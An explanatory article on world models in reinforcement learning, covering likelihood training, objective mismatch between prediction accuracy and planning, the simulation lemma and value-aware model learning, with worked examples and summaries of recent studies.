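# Value-equivalent and decision-aware world models

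## How a learned simulator is trained and used

A world model is a learned simulator. Given a situation and an action, it predicts the reward and what happens next. World models come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent (a program that acts, such as a game player or a robot controller) improves its behaviour by trying actions and observing the rewards. Trials in the real world take time and can damage equipment. Trials in a simulator are faster and put no equipment at risk, but for many tasks nobody has written a simulator by hand, so researchers fit one to recorded experience.

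Methods for training a simulator differ in what it has to predict accurately. The usual practice is to train it to predict whatever the agent will observe next. In decision-aware methods, its predictions need to be accurate only for quantities that affect decisions, chiefly the rewards that the agent's own behaviour will earn.

### States, rewards and values

The standard description of an environment is the Markov decision process. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a set of states $\mathcal{S}$, a set of actions $\mathcal{A}$, a reward $r(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, the probability $p(s'|s,a)$ that state $s'$ comes next, and a discount factor $\gamma \in [0,1)$. "Markov" means that the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi$ gives the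 probability of each action in each state.

The discount factor $\gamma$ gives a reward $k$ steps away a weight of $\gamma^k$. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates this with a column of three squares and a reward of 1 for stepping off the bottom. At $\gamma = 0$, only the lowest square has a nonzero value. At $\gamma = 1$, which is allowed here because the task ends, a detour does not reduce the return, so moving up or down from the middle square is equally good. At $\gamma = 0.9$, going down from the middle is worth 0.9 and going up first is worth about 0.73, so the shorter route is better.

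The value function of a policy is the expected discounted sum of rewards from each state when the agent follows that policy:

$$v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\, r(S_0, A_0) + \gamma\, r(S_1, A_1) + \gamma^2\, r(S_2, A_2) + \dots \;\big|\; S_0 = s \,\big]$$

Here $S_k$ and $A_k$ are the state and the action after $k$ steps, and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ averages over the policy's choices and the environment's chance events.

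Suppose a delivery robot starts at a loading dock and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9. Its policy is always to drive into the aisle, which uses battery and earns a reward of −1. From the aisle, the robot reaches the right shelf with probability 0.8, for a reward of 10, and otherwise finds the way blocked and earns nothing. Either way, the task ends. The value of the aisle is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, and the value of the dock is −1 + 0.9 × 8 = 6.2.

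### The Bellman operator

The calculation for the dock used the value of the next state to get the value of the present one. The Bellman operator does this for every state at once. It takes any guess $v$ at the value function and returns a new guess:

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi[v](s) = \sum_{a} \pi(a|s) \Big( r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} v(s')\, p(s'|s,a) \Big)$$

The outer sum averages over the policy's possible actions, and the inner sum averages over the possible next states. The term $r(s,a)$ is the immediate reward, and $v(s')$ is the old guess of the next state's value, which $\gamma$ discounts by one step. If the robot's initial guess is zero everywhere, one application gives −1 for the dock and 8 for the aisle, a second gives 6.2 and 8, and a third changes nothing. Each application multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so repeated applications converge to $v_\pi$ from any starting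 guess.

To find a better policy, the agent chooses the action that maximizes the same quantity, $r(s,a)$ plus the discounted expected next value. Suppose the dock also has a ramp, and taking it gives a reward of 7 and ends the task. The robot should take the ramp, because 7 is more than 6.2.

### A model and its three uses

An agent rarely knows $r$ and $p$. Grimm and colleagues define a model as a pair $(\tilde r, \tilde p)$ that stands in for $r$ and $p$. With a discount factor, the pair gives a Bellman operator for every policy, including policies that nobody has run. This is a large gain over a stored value function, which describes only one policy. However, the model will also return a number for the ramp even if no robot has driven up it.

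The dock example assumes that the robot observes the state, but real robots get camera images instead. Many models therefore compress the history of observations and actions into a vector, the latent state, and predict how that vector changes. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does not assume that the latent state equals the physical one; whether it is adequate depends on the question the agent uses it to answer. Two histories may justify the same reward prediction but differ in something the agent needs to know to act safely. Some designs include a decoder that turns the latent state back into an image. MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, does not require that the image be recoverable from the latent state (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019, *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*).

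A learned simulator can be used to evaluate a policy by running the policy in it many times and averaging the results. *WoVR+* (2026) tested this with two robot policies on each of three tasks, making 120 attempts in the simulator and 120 on the real robot for each policy-task pair. Each simulated attempt began from the camera images taken at the start of a real attempt. Across the six pairs, simulated and real success rates had a correlation of 0.97. Six pairs is a small sample, and a high correlation mostly shows that the simulator ranks policies well. The simulator could still overstate every success rate by the same amount.

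An agent can also search ahead before acting. It simulates candidate action sequences, adds up the predicted rewards, takes the first action of the best sequence, observes what happens and searches again. Murphy calls this decision-time planning. The number of branches in an exhaustive search to depth $d$ grows as $(|\mathcal{S}| \times |\mathcal{A}|)^d$. With ten states and four actions, looking five steps ahead means about 100 million branches, so practical planners sample a few futures or use a learned guess at good actions. This approach is flexible because engineers can train the transition model on data without rewards and later search with any reward function they like.

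The third use is to generate practice data. The pattern goes back to Dyna, an architecture that Richard Sutton published in 1990. A Dyna agent acts, updates its model from what happened, and then updates its value estimates on both real and simulated transitions. This kind of planning needs no separate algorithm because, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains, it applies the ordinary learning rule to simulated experience. One real transition can support many updates, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that one wrong transition in the model can also reinforce a wrong value many times. Wang and colleagues point out that the finished policy can keep biases it learned from the model even when it runs without the model.

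These uses depend on different properties of the model. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) links policy evaluation to correct ranking and calibrated values, planning to sensitivity to the choice of action, and policy training to resistance to exploitation. A single quality score is therefore hard to defend. The same generator may still shift from one use to another as it improves, as *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) observes of video-based simulators.

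### Likelihood training and limited capacity

The common way to fit $\tilde p$ is maximum likelihood. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the objective as

$$\max_{\tilde p}\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s') \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\log \tilde p(s'|s,a)\right]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of recorded transitions. In words: for each transition, look up the probability that the model gave to what actually happened, take the logarithm, average over the data, and adjust the model to raise the average. If the robot entered the aisle 100 times and got through 80 times, a model that puts the chance at 0.5 scores −0.69, one that puts it at 0.95 scores −0.64, and the best possible score, −0.50, goes to the model that puts it at 0.8. The reward estimate $\tilde r$ usually comes from a separate fit that minimises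 squared error.

With unlimited data and capacity, maximising this objective recovers the true $p$ wherever $\mathcal{D}$ has data. Combined with the true rewards, this $p$ gives the correct value for any policy that stays within those data. But the objective doesn't include value, so it treats a blocked aisle and a moved shadow alike as outcomes to predict, regardless of how much each affects value.

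That indifference matters when the model cannot represent everything. Even a plain table of transition probabilities has $(|\mathcal{S}|-1)\,|\mathcal{S}|\,|\mathcal{A}|$ free entries, almost four million for 1,000 states and four actions, and no table could list every possible camera image. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) defines a world model as a compression of the world's state transitions under finite computing resources. Wei and colleagues note that in complex environments the prediction error may stay above zero even with infinite data, because the model lacks the capacity or has the wrong form.

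The model therefore has to leave something out, and under likelihood training, what it leaves out depends on the statistics of the data. Murphy describes a model that learns to predict background pixels and neglects a small moving object, because the background makes up most of the error. In a 100-by-100 image, a 5-by-5 obstacle covers 25 of the 10,000 pixels, so leaving it out barely changes a loss averaged over pixels, even though it may be the only thing in the image that matters to a robot. Researchers use the term "objective mismatch" for this gap between the training target and the model's eventual use.

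One response, associated with Yann LeCun, is to stop reconstructing images, on the grounds that pixel detail wastes capacity. The Shanghai team agrees that exact pixels should not be the final goal but defends reconstruction as a check, since errors in the rebuilt image show what the latent state has lost. This is a fair objection to any model without a decoder, because its omissions may be harmless but are harder to find.

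### The loop of data, model and policy

The set $\mathcal{D}$ has to come from somewhere, and usually some policy collected it. That policy is the behaviour policy. It may be a human operator giving demonstrations or an earlier version of the agent itself. A designer could collect data once, fit the model and then plan with it, but Murphy points out the weakness of doing so: the new policy may query the model in states for which no data exist, and learn from unreliable answers. Most methods therefore go round a loop:

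> policy → actions in the real environment → recorded transitions → training of the model → search or practice inside the model → improved policy → new actions in the real environment

In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran this loop on a robot arm with tasks such as stacking blocks, opening a book and scooping peanuts into a bowl. They started with a pretrained policy and a pretrained video simulator. The robot attempted the tasks, and they retrained the simulator on those attempts and its original data, to avoid overfitting to the small new sample. The retraining mattered because demonstrations are mostly successes, and a simulator fitted to them tends to predict success too often. They then ran the policy inside the simulator, used a separate network to pick out the imagined attempts that succeeded, trained the policy on real and imagined successes, and repeated the cycle. The success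 rate rose by 39.2 percentage points over the starting policy, and they attributed an 11.6% improvement to the imagined attempts. *CoMAP* (2026) applies the same loop to agents built on language models, with a simulator that predicts the next state as text.

On-path situations and action sequences are those that the behaviour policy commonly produces, and off-path ones are those that it produces rarely or never. The difference is one of degree, and an unusual action in a familiar place is enough to make a case off-path. For a robot that always drives into the aisle, the dock is on-path and the ramp is off-path. No recorded transition involves the ramp, so likelihood training does not penalise any prediction about it. If the model puts the ramp at 3 when the truth is 7, the robot keeps to the aisle and collects more data about the aisle. This pattern is known as self-confirming.

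Errors in the other direction are easier to discover if someone checks them against reality. *Rollback* (2026) gives the example of a simulated block that stays upright when it should topple. The simulator's training data included expert demonstrations but few of the clumsy contacts that a learning policy makes. A search through the simulator's predictions can find such an error and label the result a success. The boundary also moves as the policy improves. *WoVR* (2026) addresses this by training a first simulator on the starting policy's attempts, improving the policy inside it, then collecting a limited batch of the new policy's attempts to refine the simulator.

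A theorem that Wei and colleagues quote puts the dependence on the behaviour policy into a formula. Let $J_M(\pi)$ be the expected discounted reward of policy $\pi$ in the real environment and $J_{\tilde M}(\pi)$ the model's estimate of it. Then

$$|J_{\tilde M}(\pi) - J_M(\pi)| \;\le\; \frac{\sqrt{2}\,\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\epsilon_M} \;+\; \frac{2\sqrt{2}\,\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\epsilon_\pi}$$

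where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward in a single step. The quantity $\epsilon_M$ bounds the model's average prediction error on the behaviour policy's own states and actions, and $\epsilon_\pi$ bounds how far $\pi$ departs from the behaviour policy in any state. (Both use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the gap between two probability distributions that is zero when they agree.) Better likelihood training lowers the first term and does nothing for the second. The guarantee is also loose. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\epsilon_M = 0.01$ the first term alone is about 12.7 $R_{\max}$, while no policy can earn more than 10 $R_{\max}$ in total. The bound is more useful for its shape than for its size: trust in the model falls as the policy moves away from the data, and moving away from the data is how a policy improves.

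The prediction error in $\epsilon_M$ includes every mistake about the next state, whether or not it changes a value. Grimm and colleagues argue that a model of limited capacity should use that capacity for what planning needs. Value-equivalent and decision-aware models are designed to be accurate only where decisions depend on it. For the delivery robot, a model that holds the numbers −1, 0.8 and 10 gets the value of the aisle route exactly right, even if it is wrong about the lighting, the colour of the shelves and whatever is blocking the way. Whether it must also hold the ramp's 7 depends on which policies the designer wants to evaluate with it.

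## Why accurate prediction does not guarantee good decisions

Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) coined the term "objective mismatch" in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* and were the first to study the problem systematically. They pointed out that the usual method ignores reward when fitting the model, even though the agent then uses the model to look for actions that earn reward.

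They traced the habit of training models for likelihood to system identification, a branch of control engineering. Engineers in that field drive a machine through its whole range of states, fit a model to plentiful data, and then use the model for any task they like. Likelihood is a sensible target under those conditions. A learning agent, however, collects as little data as it can, mostly on the way to one goal. Its model's likelihood score therefore measures accuracy only in a narrow region, and its planner may need the model somewhere else.

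### Likelihood and reward on two control tasks

Lambert and colleagues gathered 1,000 models of cartpole, a standard simulated task in which a cart has to keep a pole balanced, and 2,400 of half-cheetah, another in which a two-legged figure has to run. They planned with each model and compared the reward this earned with the model's likelihood on several datasets. Planning tended to earn more with models that had higher likelihood on data from expert runs, though the scatter was wide. They found no clear trend when they measured likelihood on data spread over the whole state space.

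In tests of a cartpole model after every pass through the training data, reward peaked at a very different point in training from the lowest prediction error on held-out data. That error was still falling slowly after 500 passes, but control had already got worse by then.

Lambert and colleagues took a cartpole model that earned a reward of 176 and searched for changes to its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, that would lower the reward. They heavily penalised any drop in likelihood on held-out data. The reward fell to 98 while the likelihood rose slightly. Along an expert's trajectory, the original and altered models gave similar planned controls except around one time step, where the small parameter change altered the plan. The experiment shows that a model can have a good likelihood score and still be bad for control. It does not show how often ordinary training produces such a model,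 since nobody would deliberately train one this way.

A first remedy was to give more weight to training data near an expert's trajectory. In a cartpole experiment, 25 million transitions were drawn from across the state space, and each one's training loss was multiplied by a weight proportional to $e^{-d^*}$, where $d^*$ is its distance from the expert's trajectory. This raised the reward with small training sets but made the results more variable with larger ones. Training only on points very close to the expert's trajectory made control worse, because the planner strays into states where the model has no training data. The method also requires the expert's trajectory in advance, and an agent that already had it would have less need for a model.

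A model that predicts accurately can still lead to poor decisions for at least three reasons. It may use its capacity on details that do not affect any decision. Its training may average the error over recorded data, although the planner visits other states. Or it may be trained to predict single steps but used to predict long sequences. The 2020 experiments do not separate these causes, but several 2026 studies come closer to isolating them.

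### Errors on things that no decision uses

Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, built a small environment in which they knew exactly which parts of the state affect the task. On an 8-by-8 grid, an agent has to fetch a key, open a door in a wall and reach a goal within 60 steps. Twelve numbers describe the state. Six of them affect the task: the coordinates of the agent and the key, whether the agent is carrying the key, and whether the door is open. The other six describe distractions, such as a light that toggles at every step and objects that drift at random.

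The experiment used 55 models, all with the same planner. Forty-eight of them used the true rules of the grid, with noise added after each predicted step. One setting controlled the noise on the relevant numbers, and another controlled the noise on the irrelevant ones. The other seven models were neural networks trained on recorded transitions.

For each model they computed two errors over ten predicted steps. Total error is the squared error averaged over all twelve numbers. Decision-relevant prediction error uses the same data with different weights:

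$$\text{DRPE} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\sum_j w_j\,(\hat s_{t,j}-s_{t,j})^2\right]$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps, $\hat s_{t,j}$ is the prediction for number $j$ at step $t$, and $s_{t,j}$ is the actual number. The weight $w_j$ measures how much perturbing number $j$ alone changes the best achievable value, so it is zero for the distractions.

Across the 55 models, total error had a rank correlation of −0.25 with planning success, while decision-relevant error had one of −0.84. (At −1, a lower error would always mean a higher success rate.) For example, a model with noise only on the distractions had a total error of 0.151 and a success rate of 97%, while a model with most of its noise on the relevant numbers had almost the same total error, 0.152, but a success rate of 37%.

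Even relevant errors did no damage when they were small. The planner rounds each predicted position to a grid cell, which removes any error too small to change the cell. Success stayed at 97% at low noise levels, then fell steeply as noise increased.

Which errors matter depends on the task, so a model that is good enough for one task can be wrong about what another requires. In the original task, a colour bit has no effect. In a second version of the same world, that bit determines which of two cells is the goal and which is a hazard that ends the episode. Wang, Fan and Huang compared a model with noise on the colour bit to one with equal noise on the toggling light. Both succeeded 97% of the time in the original task. In the new one, the model with colour noise dropped to 82%, often walking into the hazard, while the other stayed at 97%. The model with colour noise did worse even though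 its total error was lower (0.310 against 0.333). They describe this as a reversal of rankings, though strictly the two models went from a tie to a gap of 15 points.

Part of this result follows from the experiment's design, as they acknowledge. Their planner reads only the six relevant numbers, so noise on the others could not hurt it. They also added the noise by hand, so the experiment shows that badly placed errors harm planning, but not that likelihood training produces such errors. The 48 noisy models dominate the correlation. Among the seven trained networks, both measures correlated with success at +0.43, which is the wrong sign, although seven models are too few to rank reliably.

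Changing the training weights did not fix the problem in the trained networks. A network trained with equal weights on all twelve numbers succeeded 75% of the time, but heavier weights on the relevant numbers reduced the success rate to 35%. A network trained on the relevant numbers alone had the lowest decision-relevant error, 0.011, but succeeded only 4% of the time because its simulated sequences drifted away from anything in its training data. Extra weight on the rare moments of picking up the key and opening the door gave a 79% success rate, which is within the noise of the equal-weight result.

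The weights are hard to obtain. When Wang, Fan and Huang tried to estimate them from exploratory data, about 40% of the weight went to distractions, and the resulting measure was no better than total error. On the 48 noisy models, measuring the error in the value of the predicted state worked as well as their own measure (a correlation of −0.98 for both). Value-aware losses build on that idea, but here it required the exact value function. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* treats the picture-quality scores commonly used for video simulators as another case of the same mismatch.

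### Averages over the wrong states

A planner compares candidate plans, and some of them lead to states that the training data lack. You, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models*, worked out what this does to the quality of the chosen plan. Let $D(u)$ be the true cost of plan $u$ and $\hat D(u)$ the cost that the model predicts. The planner picks the plan $\hat u$ with the lowest predicted cost, while the truly best plan is $u^\star$. Then

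$$D(\hat u) - D(u^\star) \;\le\; 2\,\sup_{u}\,\big|\hat D(u) - D(u)\big|$$

where the supremum, in effect the largest value, runs over all the candidates. The proof is short. Suppose no predicted cost is off by more than $g$. The chosen plan's true cost is at most $g$ above its predicted cost. That predicted cost is no higher than the one for the best plan, which in turn is at most $g$ above the best plan's true cost. Adding up gives $2g$.

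The bound depends on the worst error among the candidate plans. Validation error is an average over recorded data, so even a model with zero error on every recorded transition could be wrong by any amount on a plan that goes outside those data.

A planner can choose badly because its model underestimates the cost of a bad plan or overestimates the cost of the best one. You et al. stress the first error, since a planner searches for low predicted costs and will find such plans, but they go too far in suggesting that only this error matters. A finer version of their own bound also includes the second error, which leads the planner to pass over the best plan, as with the delivery robot that never tries the ramp.

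Experiments by You and colleagues used PushT, a task in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block to a target, and TwoRoom, in which it has to pass through a door between two rooms. Three PushT models that differed only in their random seed had similar validation losses, between 0.0089 and 0.0103, but succeeded 78%, 84% and 92% of the time. Over all the runs, validation loss had a rank correlation of 0.024 with success, compared with 0.62 for a score of how well the model predicted the states that the planner could actually reach. These figures are rough because there were only three seeds per setting, and choosing between models by this score did no better than choosing by success.

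Rare events cause the same problem even when the plan is ordinary. One of the gridworld networks learned from 12,000 random transitions, which hardly ever included picking up the key. For the step where the agent picks up the key, the network predicted 0.19 for the "carrying" number, but the door opens only above 0.5. Every simulated route to the goal therefore failed, and the agent never succeeded, even though the network's average error was small on each of the twelve numbers. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) describes a similar problem in world models that language models write as code. A program can pass a test on sampled transitions while missing a rule that seldom applies, and the agent can then lose the game because of that omission.

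Smolyanskiy and Shock (2026) give the longest record of control worsening while prediction improves, in *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection*. They trained a recurrent world model, which carries memory from step to step, on 872 human-piloted episodes of LunarLander, a game in which the player lands a craft gently on a pad. They saved the model 100 times during training and planned with each saved version. In one run, the average return climbed to +153 and then collapsed, while validation loss kept improving. Five of eight runs with identical code but different seeds collapsed. One seed collapsed on one type of graphics card but not on another.

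An earlier version of their paper proposed a statistic, computed from the model's internals, that seemed to predict the collapse. They withdrew that claim after testing more runs, because the correlation between the statistic and the return, −0.71 in the original run, ranged from −0.71 to +0.79 across runs. They then screened 108 summaries computable from the model and the logged data alone. None passed a test that corrected for the number of candidates, and the most promising one failed on 12 new runs. They also dropped their claim that a policy trained inside the model beat one trained in the real game. The two policies perform about equally well, but the one trained in the model needed about 65 times fewer real transitions, so a model can still be very useful even when its validation loss is a poor guide to policy performance.

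Smolyanskiy and Shock tested whether the collapse happened because plans left the training data. The distance between imagined states and training states stayed flat in both healthy and collapsing runs, but their test stopped before the craft touched the ground, and much of the reward in LunarLander depends on the landing. The penalty for a crash is 100 points, but from 25 steps before a crash, the model predicted a loss of only 7 to 10 in every run, including the healthy ones. The cause of the collapse is still unknown, and Smolyanskiy and Shock recommend running a small number of tests with the planner in the real environment.

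### Single steps and long plans

Likelihood training usually scores one-step predictions from real states. A planner feeds each prediction back into the model, so errors can compound. In the gridworld, noise on the distractions was harmless at every search depth, but noise on the relevant numbers did more damage the deeper the planner searched. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives compounding error as the reason some methods simulate fewer than ten steps at a time.

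*One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* (Cheung and He, 2026) studies joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which encode each observation as a latent state and learn to predict the next latent state without reconstructing the image. Each model defines its own latent space, so the raw losses of two models are not directly comparable. Cheung and He measured one-step error in physical units instead. They trained a decoder to read physical quantities, such as positions, from the latent states of real images, then froze it and applied it to predicted latent states.

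One study trained LeWorldModel, a published JEPA, for five more epochs (passes through the data) and tested its planning after each one. On PushT, the first epoch cut the one-step prediction error by 32% and raised the success rate from 90.0% to 94.4%. The next four epochs cut the error by a further 11% and changed the success rate by 0.2 points. Across the 15 models saved after these epochs, five for each of three training seeds, the correlation between error and success was −0.010.

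A success rate near 95% leaves little room to improve, so success was also measured separately for starting positions where training data were sparse. Success there began at 80%, reached 89% after one epoch and ended at 87.5%, while the overall prediction error continued to fall. On TwoRoom, training cut the prediction error by 93%, but success fell by 0.7 percentage points, well within the noise.

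The measurements are noisy. On a third task, one unchanged model's success rate ranged from 58% to 84% depending on the test seed. With 50 test cases per evaluation, Cheung and He could not have detected a gain of two or three points, but they can rule out a strong, steady improvement in planning as error falls. The gain from the first epoch also matters. *Beyond Penalization* (2026) reports that models saved after 10,000 or 20,000 training steps consistently led to worse policies than the same model after 100,000. Removing gross errors helps, but lowering the average error further may not.

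*The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (Singh, 2026) reproduced LeWorldModel on TwoRoom and compared three versions of it on near and far goals. The errors in the table are divided by the error of predicting that nothing moves, so a value below 1 is better than that baseline.

| Model | One-step error | Near goals, 50 steps allowed | Far goals, 50 steps allowed | Far goals, 150 steps allowed |
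|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh's early version | 0.829 | 78% | 54% | 80% |
| Published version | 0.410 | 84% | 12% | 14% |
| Singh's corrected version | 0.116 | 94% | 20% | 26% |
| Random actions | – | 18% | 0% | 2% |

For near goals, success rose as the error fell, although with 50 episodes the differences are not conclusive. For far goals, the least accurate model did best by a wide margin. With 50 steps allowed, the two more accurate models tended to overshoot and finished farther from the goal, on average, than random actions did. Singh cautions that the early version received one image and the others received three, so the number of images could explain the result just as well as accuracy could, and that each version comes from a single training run.

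Training on longer sequences should fix the problem if one-step training is its only cause. You et al. compared the two kinds of training and found average success rates of 91.3% against 84.7% on PushT, and almost no difference on TwoRoom. They attributed part of the PushT gap to one weak seed.

### The case for likelihood

None of this contradicts the theory behind likelihood training, which rests on a result called the simulation lemma. Jiang (2024), in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, states it for a model with the correct reward function. As before, $J_M(\pi)$ is what policy $\pi$ really earns and $J_{\tilde M}(\pi)$ is the model's estimate. Let $\tilde v_\pi$ be the policy's value function inside the model, and let $d_\pi$ be the distribution of states and actions that the policy visits in the real environment, with later steps discounted.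 Then

$$|J_M(\pi)-J_{\tilde M}(\pi)| \;=\; \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\Big|\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d_\pi}\sum_{s'}\big(\tilde p(s'|s,a)-p(s'|s,a)\big)\,\tilde v_\pi(s')\Big|$$

$$\le\; \frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d_\pi}\sum_{s'}\big|\tilde p(s'|s,a)-p(s'|s,a)\big|$$

where $V_{\max}=R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ is the largest possible value. The first line is an exact equality, and it already contains the decision-aware idea: confusing two next states of equal value adds nothing to the error. The second line gives that up and counts every misplaced bit of probability. Likelihood training controls the second line.

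The quantity $1/(1-\gamma)$ is the effective horizon, about 10 steps at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 100 at $\gamma = 0.99$. The error, as a fraction of $V_{\max}$, grows linearly with this horizon. Jiang notes that this is the best possible in general, and that popular model-free methods often do worse when they have to find a policy. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* calls the growth quadratic because it measures the error in units of reward, and $V_{\max}$ itself grows with the horizon.

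Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, found the exact worst case for the value error that a given model error can cause. Suppose a state gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, with $\gamma = 0.99$, so that its value is 100. If the model wrongly includes a 0.5% chance at each step of falling into a state that gives no reward, its estimate is $1/(1-0.99\times 0.995)$, or about 67, which is a third too low. The original lemma, in the form they quote, would allow an error of 49.5 here, and for larger model errors it can allow more than the whole value, whereas their bound never does. They also show that a policy that is optimal in the model loses at most twice this kind of error when it runs in reality. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that, since the analysis can't be tightened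 much further, improvement has to come from a different training objective.

The lemma requires low model error on the states and actions the policy visits, but training produces low error on those in the data. The two errors can be related if the data cover what the policy visits. Let $d_{\mathcal D}$ be the distribution of states and actions in the data. If the ratio $d_\pi(s,a)/d_{\mathcal D}(s,a)$ never exceeds some number $C$, then the policy's average error is at most $C$ times the average error on the data. If the policy takes the ramp and the dataset doesn't include it, the ratio is infinite and the bound no longer guarantees anything.

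The data have to cover only state-action pairs, which is a weaker requirement than covering whole sequences. Suppose a corridor has 20 cells, both moves (left and right) lead to the next cell, and the behaviour policy chooses between them by coin toss. The sequence "right" 20 times in a row occurs about once in a million attempts. But each pairing of a cell with "right" occurs half the time, so $C$ is only 2, and a model can evaluate the full sequence even if it never appears in the training data. Jiang gives counterexamples showing that MuZero's loss lacks this advantage.

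Models fitted by likelihood can support very good decisions when the data have good coverage. In *Model-based RL as a Minimalist Approach to Horizon-Free and Second-Order Bounds*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) studied an agent that keeps every model whose likelihood is close to the best one. When the agent can collect new data, it plans with the most favourable of these models. When it has only a fixed dataset, it plans for the least favourable. With rewards scaled so that a whole episode earns between 0 and 1, they proved performance bounds that hardly depend on the length of the task, or not at all with a fixed dataset and a finite set of candidate models. Their theorems assume that the true environment is among the candidates, which may not hold when model capacity is limited. They also require the planner to account for what the data leave uncertain, so the guarantees don't cover an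 agent that plans with only the single most likely model.

Jiang suspects that learned models owe their poor reputation for compounding error to the loss used in practice. Few deep reinforcement learning systems fit a full probability distribution over next states by maximum likelihood. More often, the model predicts one next state, and training minimises the squared distance to the one that occurred. The lemma does not cover this loss. Suppose the environment is deterministic and the model puts an object one pixel away from its true position. The squared error is tiny, but the predicted and true distributions have no outcome in common, so the sum in the lemma takes its largest possible value, 2. If chance is involved, squared error favours the average of the outcomes. For the delivery robot, that average is a state somewhere between a clear aisle and a blocked one, which never occurs.

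Squared error is a safe training loss when the value function is smooth. If the values of two states never differ by more than $L$ times the distance between them, then a prediction that is off by a distance $x$ changes the next state's value by at most $Lx$. Many steering and balancing problems have smooth value functions, but value can change abruptly next to a hazard or at the instant a lander touches the ground.

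Jiang's explanation fits much of the evidence. The JEPA models predict a single latent state and train on squared error, and the recurrent lander model uses squared error for its physical quantities. In Lambert and colleagues' cartpole experiments, models that predicted a single next state never reached full performance, and models that predicted a distribution did better. But the model they altered to lower the reward from 176 to 98 did predict a distribution, and its likelihood was high. Poor coverage is the more likely cause in that case, because they measured likelihood on states the original agent had visited, and the altered model led to different plans.

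### What the critique establishes, and the remedies

Under the central theorem, which the critique does not refute, a model with an accurate distribution over next states wherever the relevant policies go gives accurate values. But a lower average prediction error on held-out data does not guarantee better decisions when the model has flaws that the average does not reveal. Practically every model of a complicated environment has such flaws, so developers have to test a model with its planner before they choose it. The critique does not establish that some other loss would do better. The relevance weights in the gridworld made the results worse, and a model trained with a loss that counts only errors in value still learns nothing about the ramp if the data never include it.

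Wei and colleagues sorted 46 papers on remedies for the mismatch between accurate prediction and good decisions into four groups. Distribution correction re-weights the training data or simulated data to correct for differences between the model and the environment, or between the current policy and the one that collected the data. Control as inference treats training the model and training the policy as a single probabilistic inference problem, so both share one objective. Differentiable planning makes the planner part of the network and trains the model directly to improve the resulting decisions. Value equivalence, the most common approach in their survey, requires only that the model produce the same value estimates as the real environment.

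## Training a model on its value errors

In the exact form of the simulation lemma, a wrong prediction about the next state matters only if it changes the expected next value. Value-aware model learning (VAML) uses that change as its training loss. Farahmand, Barreto and Nikovski (2017) introduced VAML in *Value-Aware Loss Function for Model-based Reinforcement Learning* as an alternative to likelihood training, which they considered overkill.

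Suppose for the moment that the agent already knows the value function $v$. For one state and action, the value-aware loss is the squared difference between two expected next values, one from the environment and one from the model:

$$\Big(\sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,v(s') \;-\; \sum_{s'} \tilde p(s'|s,a)\,v(s')\Big)^2$$

Suppose an action has three conceivable next states, A, B and C, with values 0, 5 and 10. In reality, the action leads to A half the time and to C half the time, and never to B. The table compares two models of this action.

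| | A | B | C | Expected next value | Average log-likelihood | Value-aware loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 5 | −0.69 | 0 |
| Model 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5.5 | −0.80 | 0.25 |
| Model 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 | −∞ | 0 |

Model 1 scores better under likelihood training because it is close to the true distribution. Model 2 gets the worst possible likelihood score because it gives zero probability to both outcomes that occur. But model 2 has the lower value-aware loss, and it is the right choice for a Bellman update with these values. It gives exactly the correct next value, while model 1 overestimates it by 0.5.

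Model 2 is right only because B's value is exactly halfway between the other two. If B were worth 2, model 2 would predict an expected value of 2 and model 1 would predict 5.2, while the true value would still be 5. This action never leads to B, so the agent's experience of it gives no information about B's value.

### The worst case over a set of value functions

An agent doesn't know its value function when it trains the model, because it needs the model to work the value function out. Farahmand and colleagues dealt with this by guarding against every value function that the planner might produce. Let $\mathcal F$ be the set of such functions and $d_{\mathcal D}$ the distribution of states and actions in the data. The original loss, as Farahmand (2018) restates it in *Iterative Value-Aware Model Learning*, is

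$$\mathcal L_{\text{VAML}}(\tilde p) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d_{\mathcal D}}\Bigg[\sup_{v\in\mathcal F}\Big(\sum_{s'}\big(p(s'|s,a)-\tilde p(s'|s,a)\big)\,v(s')\Big)^2\Bigg]$$

For each state and action, the method finds the function in $\mathcal F$ that gives the model its largest error, and squares that error. It then averages the squared errors over the data and chooses the model with the lowest average.

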